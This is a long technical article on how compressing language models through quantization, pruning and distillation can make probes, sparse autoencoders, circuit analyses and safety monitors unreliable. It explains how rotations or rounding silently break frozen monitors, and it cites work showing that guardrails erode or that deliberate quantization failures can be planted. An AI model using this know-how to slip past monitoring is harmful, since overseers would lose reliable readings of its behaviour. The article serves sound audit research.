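# Does compressing language models make them harder to audit?

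## How language models are compressed and how they are audited

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an activation, a vector of numbers, for every token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each token separately.

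Compression means changing a trained model so that it takes less memory or computation to run, while trying to keep its outputs the same. The method is usually quantization (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits), pruning (deleting weights or whole parts of the network) or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). An audit examines a model to establish how it behaves, or why, for someone who must rely on it, such as a regulator or a hospital.

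Auditors often examine one version of a model while the public uses another, cheaper one. This raises two concerns that people tend to confuse. The first is carry-over, or whether findings and tools from the original model are still valid for the compressed one. The second is readability, or how well anyone can examine the compressed model with tools newly fitted to it. A compressed model can have poor carry-over but good readability, as when a detector built on the original model fails on the compressed version but works well once someone refits it.

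### Why developers compress, and how often

The first limit on running a large language model is memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) point out in *GPTQ* that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion weights fills 326 GB at the usual 16 bits a weight, which was more than any single graphics processor could hold. At 3 bits a weight, the same model needs about 61 GB. Frantar and colleagues ran a compressed model of that size on one 80 GB processor, and it generated text about 3.25 times as fast as the 16-bit version.

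According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the developer of the Claude models spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which was at most 27% of its computing bill. Anthropic also says that customers want more than its hardware can supply. A company in that position benefits from making tokens cheaper to produce both because it spends less on each one and because it can sell the capacity it frees.

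Closed developers seldom publish the precision at which they serve their models, so evidence on how common compression is comes mainly from models anyone can download. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Quantization rose fivefold, and new intermediaries appeared who quantize and repackage other people's models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, looked at 66,909 models on the same site, leaving out small files and those with fewer than two "likes". Quantized versions made up 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the bottom four fifths. When the models were ranked by downloads instead, the two shares hardly differed. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a quantized release as a working copy of a model they already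 know and don't bother to like it.

Nearly all models that people run on their own computers are quantized. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) counted 305 eligible files from 15 model lines in the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found that 291 were quantized. The count included only files of 8 GB or less, which makes quantized files more likely to appear, but 8 GB is also about the largest size an ordinary laptop can run.

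Developers now build compression into leading models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese open model, describes a network of 1.6 trillion weights that uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Most of the weights are in "experts", sub-networks that the model switches on as needed, and DeepSeek trained these to run in 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, with prices from July 2026, lists the model in a 4-bit format for every Nvidia system it prices.

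Researchers who examine language models sometimes use compressed copies too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because the full versions would not fit in the available processor memory, so its findings strictly apply only to those copies.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid, which has only 16 values at 4 bits. For example, on a grid that runs from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 round to 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The file stores the whole numbers 7, −3, 1 and 0, along with the step size. A block of 16 to 128 neighbouring weights typically shares one step size. When the model runs, the software multiplies the whole numbers by the step size to recover the rounded weights.

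The harm this does depends on the inputs the weights multiply. Suppose the four weights feed one neuron, which adds up each input times its weight. If all four inputs are 1, the output falls from 0.55 to 0.5. If the fourth input is 20 and the others are 1, the output should be 1.31 but is still 0.5, because the fourth weight has become zero. Such uneven inputs are normal in large models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a few activation dimensions were about 100 times larger than typical values.

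More careful methods therefore use activations as well as weights. GPTQ, a method by Frantar and colleagues, rounds a layer's weights column by column and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset each error. The aim is to change the layer's output on sample text as little as possible, which means keeping ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W holds the original weights, Ŵ the rounded weights and X the layer's inputs. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) rescales the weights before rounding so that the weights multiplied by the largest activations lose the least precision.

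Activation quantization rounds the vectors the model computes as it runs, so the error varies with the text. Cache quantization rounds the attention cache, which stores information about earlier tokens that the model uses to process each new one. It can leave the weights unchanged. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* that this cache often takes up more memory than the weights.

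How a model is compressed can matter as much as the number of bits. Seven of Patodiya's 305 files each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision files of the same models worked fine. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical results, so the damage came from plain rounding rather than corrupted files. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, weighting the rounding errors by activation statistics raised the score at three precision levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks, with the mix of bit widths unchanged. All seven failures were extreme cases, 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with four billion weights or fewer. Still, neither the library's pages nor the files recorded any functional test, and an auditor cannot identify the model being tested from a label like "3-bit".

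A label such as "4-bit" usually describes only part of a model. *Reading Between the Dots* used a "4-bit" copy of Kimi K2 in which only the expert weights were in 4 bits and the attention weights stayed at 16.

These methods are applied after training and are called post-training quantization. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training, so that the model adapts to the rounded values. DeepSeek used this method for the V4 experts, which complicates comparisons of the model before and after compression. NVIDIA (2026) released a 4-bit conversion of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series, and compared it with a source model whose experts were already 4-bit. The conversion left the values of those 4-bit weights unchanged and added rounding of activations.

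### Pruning

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero. To remove half of the four weights above, it sets 0.12 and 0.04 to zero.

Sun and colleagues proposed a rule called Wanda, which scores a weight by its size times the size of the input it multiplies:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all the tokens of a calibration text. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages for this text. Wanda compares scores separately for each output and removes the weights with the lowest scores. If the norms of the four inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 20, the scores are 0.70, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.80. Wanda then removes −0.31 and 0.12 and keeps 0.04, which magnitude pruning would have removed.

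Sun and colleagues measured the difference in whole models by removing half the weights in the linear layers of Meta's LLaMA-7B, without retraining. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. The much larger LLaMA-2-70B lost almost no accuracy with Wanda, going from 67.1% to 67.0%.

Scattered zeros save less time than expected because ordinary processors cannot easily skip them. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, give this as a reason to prefer structured pruning, which removes entire neurons, attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) or layers. To choose which layers to remove, they compare the vectors entering and leaving each attention layer. They first remove layers where the two vectors point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity close to 1), because those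 layers change their input little.

Removing attention layers can have surprisingly little effect on a model's accuracy. In earlier experiments that Tropeano and colleagues report, removing eight attention layers from Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, lowered average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 0.534.

### Distillation

Distillation starts from a trained model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to give the same outputs. For each possible next token i the teacher computes a raw score f_i(x), called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

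$$p_i^T(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

The student does the same with its own scores. The temperature T flattens the probabilities when it is above 1, so that the student also learns from the small differences among tokens the teacher thought unlikely. Training then minimises the average gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q, over a set of N texts, the standard loss that Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give:

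$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_k) \,\|\, q(x_k)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over tokens of p · log(p / q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09.

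Quantization and one-shot pruning alter an existing network, so each remaining weight can be matched to the weight it came from. Distillation trains a new network, called the student, which has its own weights and often a different shape. The training loss compares only the student's outputs with its teacher's. DistilGPT2, the student that Haskins and Adams study most closely, has 82 million weights and 6 layers, while its teacher, GPT-2, has 124 million weights and 12 layers.

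Some developers combine the methods. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish-language model made with structured pruning and distillation, a combination that falls between altering a network and training a new one. DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialist teachers into a single V4 student to merge their skills, so the student did not need to be smaller. It also reversed the usual divergence to D_KL(student ‖ teacher) and computed it on text the student had generated. The reversed divergence mostly penalises the student for assigning high probability to tokens that are improbable under the teacher, whereas the usual one mostly penalises it for assigning too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

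### What a compressed model has to pass

Makers of compressed models usually accept them on two kinds of evidence. One is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

The term inside the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it picked at random from four options each time.

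Researchers also judge compressed models by benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on a standard set of questions. Frantar and colleagues judged GPTQ mainly on perplexity, with some accuracy tests, and Sun and colleagues used both measures for Wanda. Tropeano and colleagues say that most pruning studies report accuracy and running time.

A 2026 example is the model card NVIDIA published with its compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It compares the model with its source on seven benchmarks of skills such as science, coding and tool use. The largest drop is one point, from 74.7 to 73.7, on a test of work in a computer terminal. This is good evidence that the model kept its abilities, but none of the benchmarks measures whether it refuses dangerous requests, and an average can stay steady while individual answers change.

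### The tools of an audit

Audit tools differ in how much of a model's internals they examine. Behavioural tests examine only its outputs, so they don't require access to its weights. The auditor gives the model prompts, scores the answers and reports a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused or tasks it solved. Patodiya's check of the Ollama files was a simple behavioural test that ran the code each model wrote. Behavioural tests support claims only about prompts like the ones tested, and they don't show why the model gave a particular answer.

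Auditors can try to explain why a model gave a particular answer to a prompt. Attribution methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, which Tropeano and colleagues use, hide different words in many copies of the prompt and record how the model's confidence in its answer changes. They use these changes to score each word, and the auditor compares the scores to judge which words the answer depended on most. A self-explanation is easier to get because the model writes it. Wang and colleagues study two kinds, plain-language justifications and counterfactuals (the smallest edits to the input that would change the answer). An explanation can be plausible (convincing to its reader) without being faithful (reflecting what the model did).

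A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, that uses the model's internal activations at one layer to predict a property of the text or of the model's state, such as whether a request is harmful. The auditor fits the probe on labelled examples and tests it on others. If it predicts well, the information is present at that layer in a form that a simple formula can extract. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

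Researchers commonly grade probes by AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. In Wu and colleagues' work on predicting which models become popular, a classifier that always answers "unpopular" is right 88.9% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe for rare harmful requests could likewise have high accuracy without detecting any of them. One limitation of AUROC is that it doesn't account for the cut-off at which the auditor raises an alarm.

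With a probe, the auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list. It is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set it out in three lines:

$$h = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

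$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The encoder (W_E, b_E) turns the activation into a much longer vector h, and the function σ helps keep most entries of h at zero. The decoder (W_D, b_D) rebuilds the activation from the nonzero entries. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of h corresponds to one direction in the dictionary, called a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is active and looking for what they share.

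An SAE takes activations from one place in the network, such as the output of an attention layer or an MLP layer, and returns a list of active features for each token. From this list, an auditor might conclude that a feature for deception was active as the model wrote a sentence. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how accurate the feature's label and the SAE's reconstruction are. One way to check the reconstruction is to replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the text. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so an auditor would want to reuse an old one on a compressed model.

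Circuit analysis is the most far-reaching of the audit methods. A circuit is a set of connected components, usually attention heads and MLP layers, that together carry out a task. The analyst needs the whole model, a narrow task, and pairs of prompts, one of which has the crucial information scrambled. Haskins and Adams looked for the circuit GPT-2 uses to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and so on). They ablated components one at a time by replacing their activations with averages from scrambled prompts. They kept each component whose ablation reduced the model's preference for the right number over a wrong one by at least 20%, measured as the difference between the two logits.

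The surviving components alone kept about 81% of that preference. When Haskins and Adams disabled the circuit and left everything else running, the difference fell from 6.12, or odds of roughly 450 to 1 for the right number, to −0.28, a slight lean towards the wrong one. They also ran the test in reverse using activation patching, copying activations from an intact prompt into a run on a scrambled one and measuring how much of the preference for the right answer returned.

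An auditor who has done all this can say which parts of the model produce a behaviour, but only for one task and one style of prompt. None of the shallower tools can support a claim that strong. The method takes a lot of work because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of components. Haskins and Adams chose small models for their main study because full circuits are hard to extract and compare in large ones.

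## Why compression could make an audit unreliable

A compressed model can match the original on every benchmark its maker publishes and still give an auditor different readings. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. Developers tune compression to preserve a model's outputs on ordinary text.
2. Many different internal states can produce the same outputs.
3. Audits read internal states, or behaviour too rare to affect an average score.
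4. So preserved accuracy does not show that an audit of the original model still holds.

The conclusion is about evidence, since all three premises could be true even if every probe and circuit still worked perfectly on the compressed model. The premises fit some kinds of compression much better than others.

### What developers tune compression to keep

*OptRot* (2025), which describes a quantization method, states the ideal goal as minimising the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the quantized model's. Doing this directly is slow because it takes repeated passes through the whole model, so *OptRot* minimises a sum of layer-by-layer errors instead. The text used for tuning is usually generic. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses 800 samples from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. These objectives do not include refusals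 or deception. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier findings that quantization can remove the guardrails a model learned in training while perplexity stays low.

The layer-by-layer substitute weakens the premise, though, because keeping each layer's output close to the original also keeps the activations close, and probes take activations as input. The premise therefore fits standard distillation, which compares only final outputs, better than it fits GPTQ and similar methods. Developers can also optimize for properties that matter to auditors. *Q-realign* (2026) adds a second term to the layer-wise loss that pushes the activations of benign and malicious inputs apart. That should make it easier to fit a new probe for harmful requests, although the cut-off of a probe fitted before compression might now be in the wrong place.

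### The same outputs from different internals

Rotation-based quantization is the clearest example of this. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) multiplies the activations that pass between layers by a rotation matrix Q and builds the reverse rotation into the weights applied to them, so the two cancel. The normalisation step in between doesn't interfere, because it divides a vector by its size, which rotation doesn't change. Before rounding, the rotated model computes exactly the same outputs as the original. QuaRot uses the rotation to spread unusually large activation values over many dimensions, which makes the rounding less harmful. SpinQuant works the same way but learns some of its rotations instead of drawing them at random.

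Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and a probe has weights (1, −2). The score is 3 − 2 = 1, and the auditor treats anything above zero as harmful. A quarter turn moves the activation to (−1, 3). The frozen probe, left as it was, now gives −1 − 6 = −7, so the verdict reverses even though the model's outputs have not changed at all. If the auditor gives the probe the same quarter turn, its weights become (2, 1) and the score is −2 + 3 = 1 again. This works for any rotation, in any number of dimensions:

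$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w^\top Q^\top Q\,x = w\cdot x$$

The auditor has lost carry-over and kept all of the readability.

A random rotation in a space with thousands of dimensions makes a frozen probe almost useless. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its rotated copy is typically about 1/64, so the old probe points nearly at right angles to the signal. An auditor who tests the probe on a few dozen labelled examples will see that it does little better than chance, but someone who leaves it running as a monitor may not notice, because it still returns a number for every prompt.

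Separately trained models can differ in the same way. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, each trained from a different random start. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between the two copies. With the rotation applied, the share of variance the SAE explained came within 0.025 of its original score. A common check, which compares the dictionary directions of SAEs trained on different copies, had not detected the failure, and 98% of features appeared to match. McCann did not test compressed models, but the same fix should work for any compressed model that differs from its original mainly by a rotation.

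Only some compression software causes this problem. QuaRot and SpinQuant merge the main rotation into the stored weights, so anyone who reads activations between layers gets rotated ones. Other implementations rotate just before rounding and undo the rotation afterwards, so probes trained on the original model still line up with the activations. Both kinds of compressed model might be labelled "4-bit, rotated", so the label wouldn't show which method was used.

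If a compressed model has poor readability for probes, it also has poor carry-over. A frozen probe is one of the probes an auditor could fit to the compressed model, so the best refitted probe does at least as well. But carry-over can be poor even when readability is good, as the quarter turn shows, so testing only frozen probes cannot establish that a compressed model is harder to examine.

### How far matching outputs constrain the internals

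One reply to the premise about internal states is that outputs constrain them more than the rotation example suggests. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that if two language models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, their last-layer activations are equal up to an invertible linear map, provided the activations and the token vectors span the whole space. Such a map can make a frozen probe fail, but some other linear probe will give identical scores on the second model. Exact equality of outputs therefore preserves readability at the last layer, but not necessarily carry-over.

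A compressed model only approximates the original's outputs, and the guarantee doesn't hold for approximate matches. Nielsen and colleagues proved this by constructing a counterexample. A language model has one vector for each token, and it computes a token's logit by comparing that vector with the last activation. They made a second model from an existing one by shuffling which vector belonged to which token and adjusting the activations to match. Then they lengthened all the token vectors in both models. As the vectors grew, both models put nearly all their probability on the same top token, so the KL divergence between them fell towards zero. The activations did not change, and no linear map connected one model's activations to the other's.

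In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that closeness does carry over to the activations if one measures it in logits instead of probabilities. The KL divergence controls the logits only loosely:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here d_logit is the typical distance between the two models' logits, and both models give every token a probability of at least τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for any realistic divergence.

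These results cover only the last layer, while many probes read middle layers, and nobody would train a model like the shuffled one. Quantization starts from the original's weights, so it is unlikely to produce such an unusual model. Distillation is a more plausible risk. In the 2026 experiments, on synthetic data and images, students trained on KL divergence preserved less of what a linear probe could read in the teacher than students trained to match logits. The evidence from language models is less worrying. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that refitted probes could still read six coarse concepts in much narrower students, with an average change of 1.27 percentage points. But these concepts, such as whether a text is in French or contains code, are among the easiest to detect.

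### Rare behaviour and average scores

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, to 4 bits. At the best settings they found, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on factual questions asked without reference text fell by 10–23%. After compression, each model failed 43–51% of the questions that it alone had answered correctly before. Of the questions all four had answered correctly, three models failed 6–9% and the smallest failed 19%. A model's original confidence in an answer added little to the prediction of which answers it would lose, so an auditor cannot find the fragile answers just by looking for low confidence.

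Many of the behaviours that auditors care about, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request, are rare in this sense. Their rarity may make them fragile under compression too, although Sathyanarayanan and Xu's evidence that compression loses rarer items first comes only from factual questions.

Their results also provide the best evidence in favour of the usual metrics. When they compared two compressed versions of the same model, the one with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more factual accuracy in 33 of 34 cases. Perplexity can therefore help an auditor choose between two compressed versions, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy each has lost. On Llama-3.2-3B, quantization and random noise of the same power gave perplexities of 8.84 and 8.94, yet the quantized model lost 227 of 777 correct answers and the noisy one lost 506.

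### When rounding changes a verdict

A probe's verdict depends on which side of a cut-off its score falls. Write the score as s = w · x − c, where x is the activation, w is the probe's direction with length 1, and c is the cut-off. Compression adds an error ε to the activation, so the new score is

$$s' = w\cdot(x+\varepsilon) - c = s + w\cdot\varepsilon$$

The verdict flips only if w · ε pushes the score towards the cut-off by more than the margin, |s|. Any part of the error ε at right angles to w has no effect on the score, however large.

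If the error has length r and points in a random direction in d dimensions, its squared length is spread evenly, and each direction gets about r²/d. The typical shift in the score is then

$$|w\cdot\varepsilon| \approx \frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For an error of length 5 in 4,096 dimensions, that is 5/64, or about 0.08. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rounding rotated activations to 4 bits leaves an error with 2.1–2.6% of the signal's power, so the error is about 15% as long as the activation. An error of length 5 would therefore correspond to an activation of length about 33.

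When the typical shift is 0.08, a verdict with a margin of 1 essentially never flips, because that would take a shift about 13 times the typical size. At a margin of 0.2, about one verdict in 200 flips, and at 0.05 about one in four does. Individual verdicts can change this way while the average barely moves. If a probe's scores are widely spread, the flips fall on the borderline prompts and its AUROC stays almost the same. This is also a reason to expect compression to damage weak SAE features first, since their activations are already close to zero.

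If compression lowers every score by the same amount, say 0.3, the ranking of prompts and the AUROC don't change. But if the monitor's cut-off is 0, every harmful prompt that used to score between 0 and 0.3 now gets past it. The auditor can fix this by lowering the cut-off by the same amount, without fitting a new probe.

### Why real errors are not random

The figure of 0.08 assumes that the error has no preferred direction. If the error pointed exactly along the probe's direction, the shift would be 5. Harmful quantization errors can be produced deliberately. In *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, Frank and Ardis (2025) trained image classifiers to work normally at full precision and fail once quantized, and several lost between 10% and 65% in accuracy.

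Ordinary quantization is less extreme, but its errors still have preferred directions. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the 50 main directions of the quantization error in Llama-3.1-8B with the 50 main directions of the original activations. The overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits, where 1 is complete overlap. Two random sets of 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.01, so the paper's description of the 4-bit error as resembling random noise seems too generous. If 30% of the error's power fell within 50 directions that included the probe's own, the typical shift would be 0.39 instead of 0.08, enough to flip many verdicts that would be safe if the error were random.

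Outliers are one cause, because the largest value in an activation sets the step size for all the others, and a large step rounds them coarsely. For example, if a 4-bit grid has seven steps on each side of zero, the activation (1, 1, 1, 20) gets a step of 20/7, or about 2.9, and all three 1s round to zero. A probe that adds up the first three entries then gives 0 instead of 3. The errors don't cancel as random ones would, because each of them is −1.

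Rotating before rounding avoids most of this. One suitable rotation turns the same activation into (11.5, −9.5, −9.5, 9.5), which has the same length and no outlier, so the step shrinks to about 1.6. After rounding and rotating back, the activation is roughly (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 20.5), and the probe's score is 2.5. So although the rotation ruins a frozen probe, it can also protect the information the probe uses. An auditor who undoes the rotation or refits the probe is better off than with plain rounding.

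The effect is large in real models. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that 4-bit rounding turned 93–98% of the values entering one type of MLP weight matrix into zeros in the unrotated models they measured. With full rotation, only 19–22% of the values became zeros, and these held only 0.5% of the signal's power. In a separate test, they rounded the activations at a single point in the network to 3 bits and measured how well the model could copy a repeated sequence. The model kept 0.1% of its original accuracy with plain rounding, 68% with random noise of the same size, and 98% with rounding in a rotated frame.

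The effect of rotation depends on the rotation chosen and on the model. When Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA-2 7B, with weights and activations at 4 bits, the best and worst versions differed by 13 points of average accuracy. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), rotating before cache quantization can make matters worse when a model's safety signals lie in the outlier dimensions.

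### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

A frozen tool can still work if compression only adds noise to the model's original computation, but not if that computation no longer happens. Zhou and colleagues argue that 4-bit quantization usually causes the first problem, which they call signal degradation, and that 2-bit quantization usually causes the second, which they call computation collapse.

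They gave models simple factual prompts, such as "The capital of [X] is", and concentrated on the prompts that the original answered correctly and the 4-bit version got wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B there were 2,116 of these out of 7,777. On those failures the two kinds of damage look quite different:

| Measurement | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer among all tokens | Usually still near the top | In the thousands |
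| Overlap of main activation directions with the original | Above 0.8 | Near 0 |
| Overlap of the most active MLP neurons with the original | High | About 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs to the original | About 0.8 | Near 0 |

The most direct evidence came from activation patching, in which Zhou and colleagues copied activations from the original model into the quantized one at the last token of the subject's name. In the 4-bit model this often restored the right answer, so the later layers could still use the original model's activations. In the 2-bit model it had almost no effect. Rounding just the first two layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on questions that the original and the 4-bit model both got right, and rounding the first six cut it to 2.5%.

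Zhou and colleagues could also repair the 4-bit models without retraining. They kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision and amplified the model's most confident intermediate prediction, which recovered 64–81% of the failed questions across four models. These figures somewhat overstate the repair because the test included only questions the 4-bit models had failed, so the starting score was zero. The same protection did not repair the 2-bit models, and neither did a more elaborate correction method. The study covered only weight quantization and mainly factual recall, so degradation may look different when developers also round activations.

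Degradation is harder for auditors to deal with than collapse. A collapsed model fails almost everything, as did the seven broken files Patodiya found in Ollama's library, so anyone who runs it will notice. On a degraded model, old tools should partly work and refitted ones should work well, but nobody can tell from the outside which findings have become less reliable.

Collapse also depends on more than the number of bits. *ParetoQ* (2025) reports good accuracy at 2 and 3 bits from models trained with rounding applied, so the collapse comes from rounding a model after training. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 76 combinations of model, method and precision, and finds that models at the same bit width range from nearly intact to badly damaged.

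### Damage that the rest of the network covers up

A network's outputs can stay steady after compression because other parts make up for the damaged ones. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why quantized models do so well. Trained networks accumulate much less error from layer to layer than random ones, which helps auditors who read the activations. The output layer also tends to preserve the scores of the top-ranked tokens, so the answer can stay the same even when the activations contain errors.

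Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this compensation in one well-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, find the name and raise its logit. Others, called copy-suppression heads, push it back down. Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads and tracked the gap between the two names' logits, using an exact accounting identity:

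$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the support for the right name that the damaged heads no longer provide, and H is how much the final gap shrinks. R is how much less the copy-suppression heads push down because there is less to suppress. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is a small correction for the final normalisation.

Quantizing ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits with a deliberately poor method reduced their direct support for the right name by 1.70 logits, but the output gap fell by only 0.54. The gap was about 4.3 before the damage, so the model would usually still pick the right name. If an auditor had traced the answer to those ten heads in the original model, that explanation would greatly overstate their contribution in the compressed one, and the benchmark score would show little sign of the change.

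How much other heads compensate for damaged ones depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after switching off enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of support. The smallest model made up the whole loss, while in the largest, with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits reached the output. Quantizing the heads gave a similar trend, with the share of the damage that reached the output rising from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though unevenly in between. To check that other heads were compensating, they froze the responding heads at their normal outputs. In the smallest model, 0.73 logits of a loss of about 0.8 then reached the output, where none had before.

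Larger models may well suffer less damage from compression. This qualifies the claim in the paper's subtitle that compression hurts more as language models scale, because Gupta and colleagues compared models with equal damage. Sun and colleagues' pruning reduced LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy far less than that of a 7-billion-weight model. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) draws on 268 training runs and finds that quantization error falls as models grow and rises with the amount of training data. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that the damage from quantization jumps as developers lower the learning rate late in training, whatever the amount of data.

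If larger models mask less of the damage from compression, as the trend with size suggests, output tests are a better guide to their internal changes. The gap between steady outputs and changed internals should then be widest in small models. This inference rests on one retrieval task and simulated quantization of selected heads. Gupta and colleagues also left the copy-suppression heads undamaged, which a real compression method would not do.

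### What the calibration text leaves out

Many compression methods run the model on a small sample of text to determine what to keep. For their GPTQ models, Zhou and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. GPTQ limits errors in a layer's output only for the inputs the layer receives on this sample. If some direction never appears among those inputs, errors along it don't change the layer's output on the sample, so GPTQ does nothing to reduce them.

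Pruning can delete a weight that matters little on ordinary web pages but a lot on a dangerous request. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input. Suppose a weight of 0.70 reads an input whose norm on ordinary web pages is 0.05. Its score is 0.035, so Wanda would delete it before a weight of 0.04 whose input has a norm of 1. If a request about nerve agents later raises the first input to 20, the neuron's output is off by 14. Testing on more ordinary web pages would not reveal this error, because the input stays small on them.

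The choice of calibration sample affects which abilities survive compression. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) concludes that text of any single difficulty, measured by perplexity, cannot support all of a model's abilities, and recommends mixing easy and hard passages. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) finds that memorised facts are particularly sensitive to the size of the sample. Neither result is about refusals or hidden behaviours, but an auditor could reasonably ask a developer what calibration text they used and whether it included any harmful requests.

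Plain rounding avoids this problem because it uses no calibration text and moves each weight by at most half a rounding step. Ashkboos and colleagues report that, with rotation, LLaMA-2 models lost nothing when rounded this way to 6 or 8 bits. At lower precision, developers have more to gain from calibration, so they have more reason to use it despite what the calibration text leaves out.

### Retraining after compression

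Developers often retrain a model after pruning it, or train it with rounding in place, and distillation consists entirely of training. Training can move a computation elsewhere in the model as long as the outputs are correct, whereas rounding alone can only make small changes to the existing weights.

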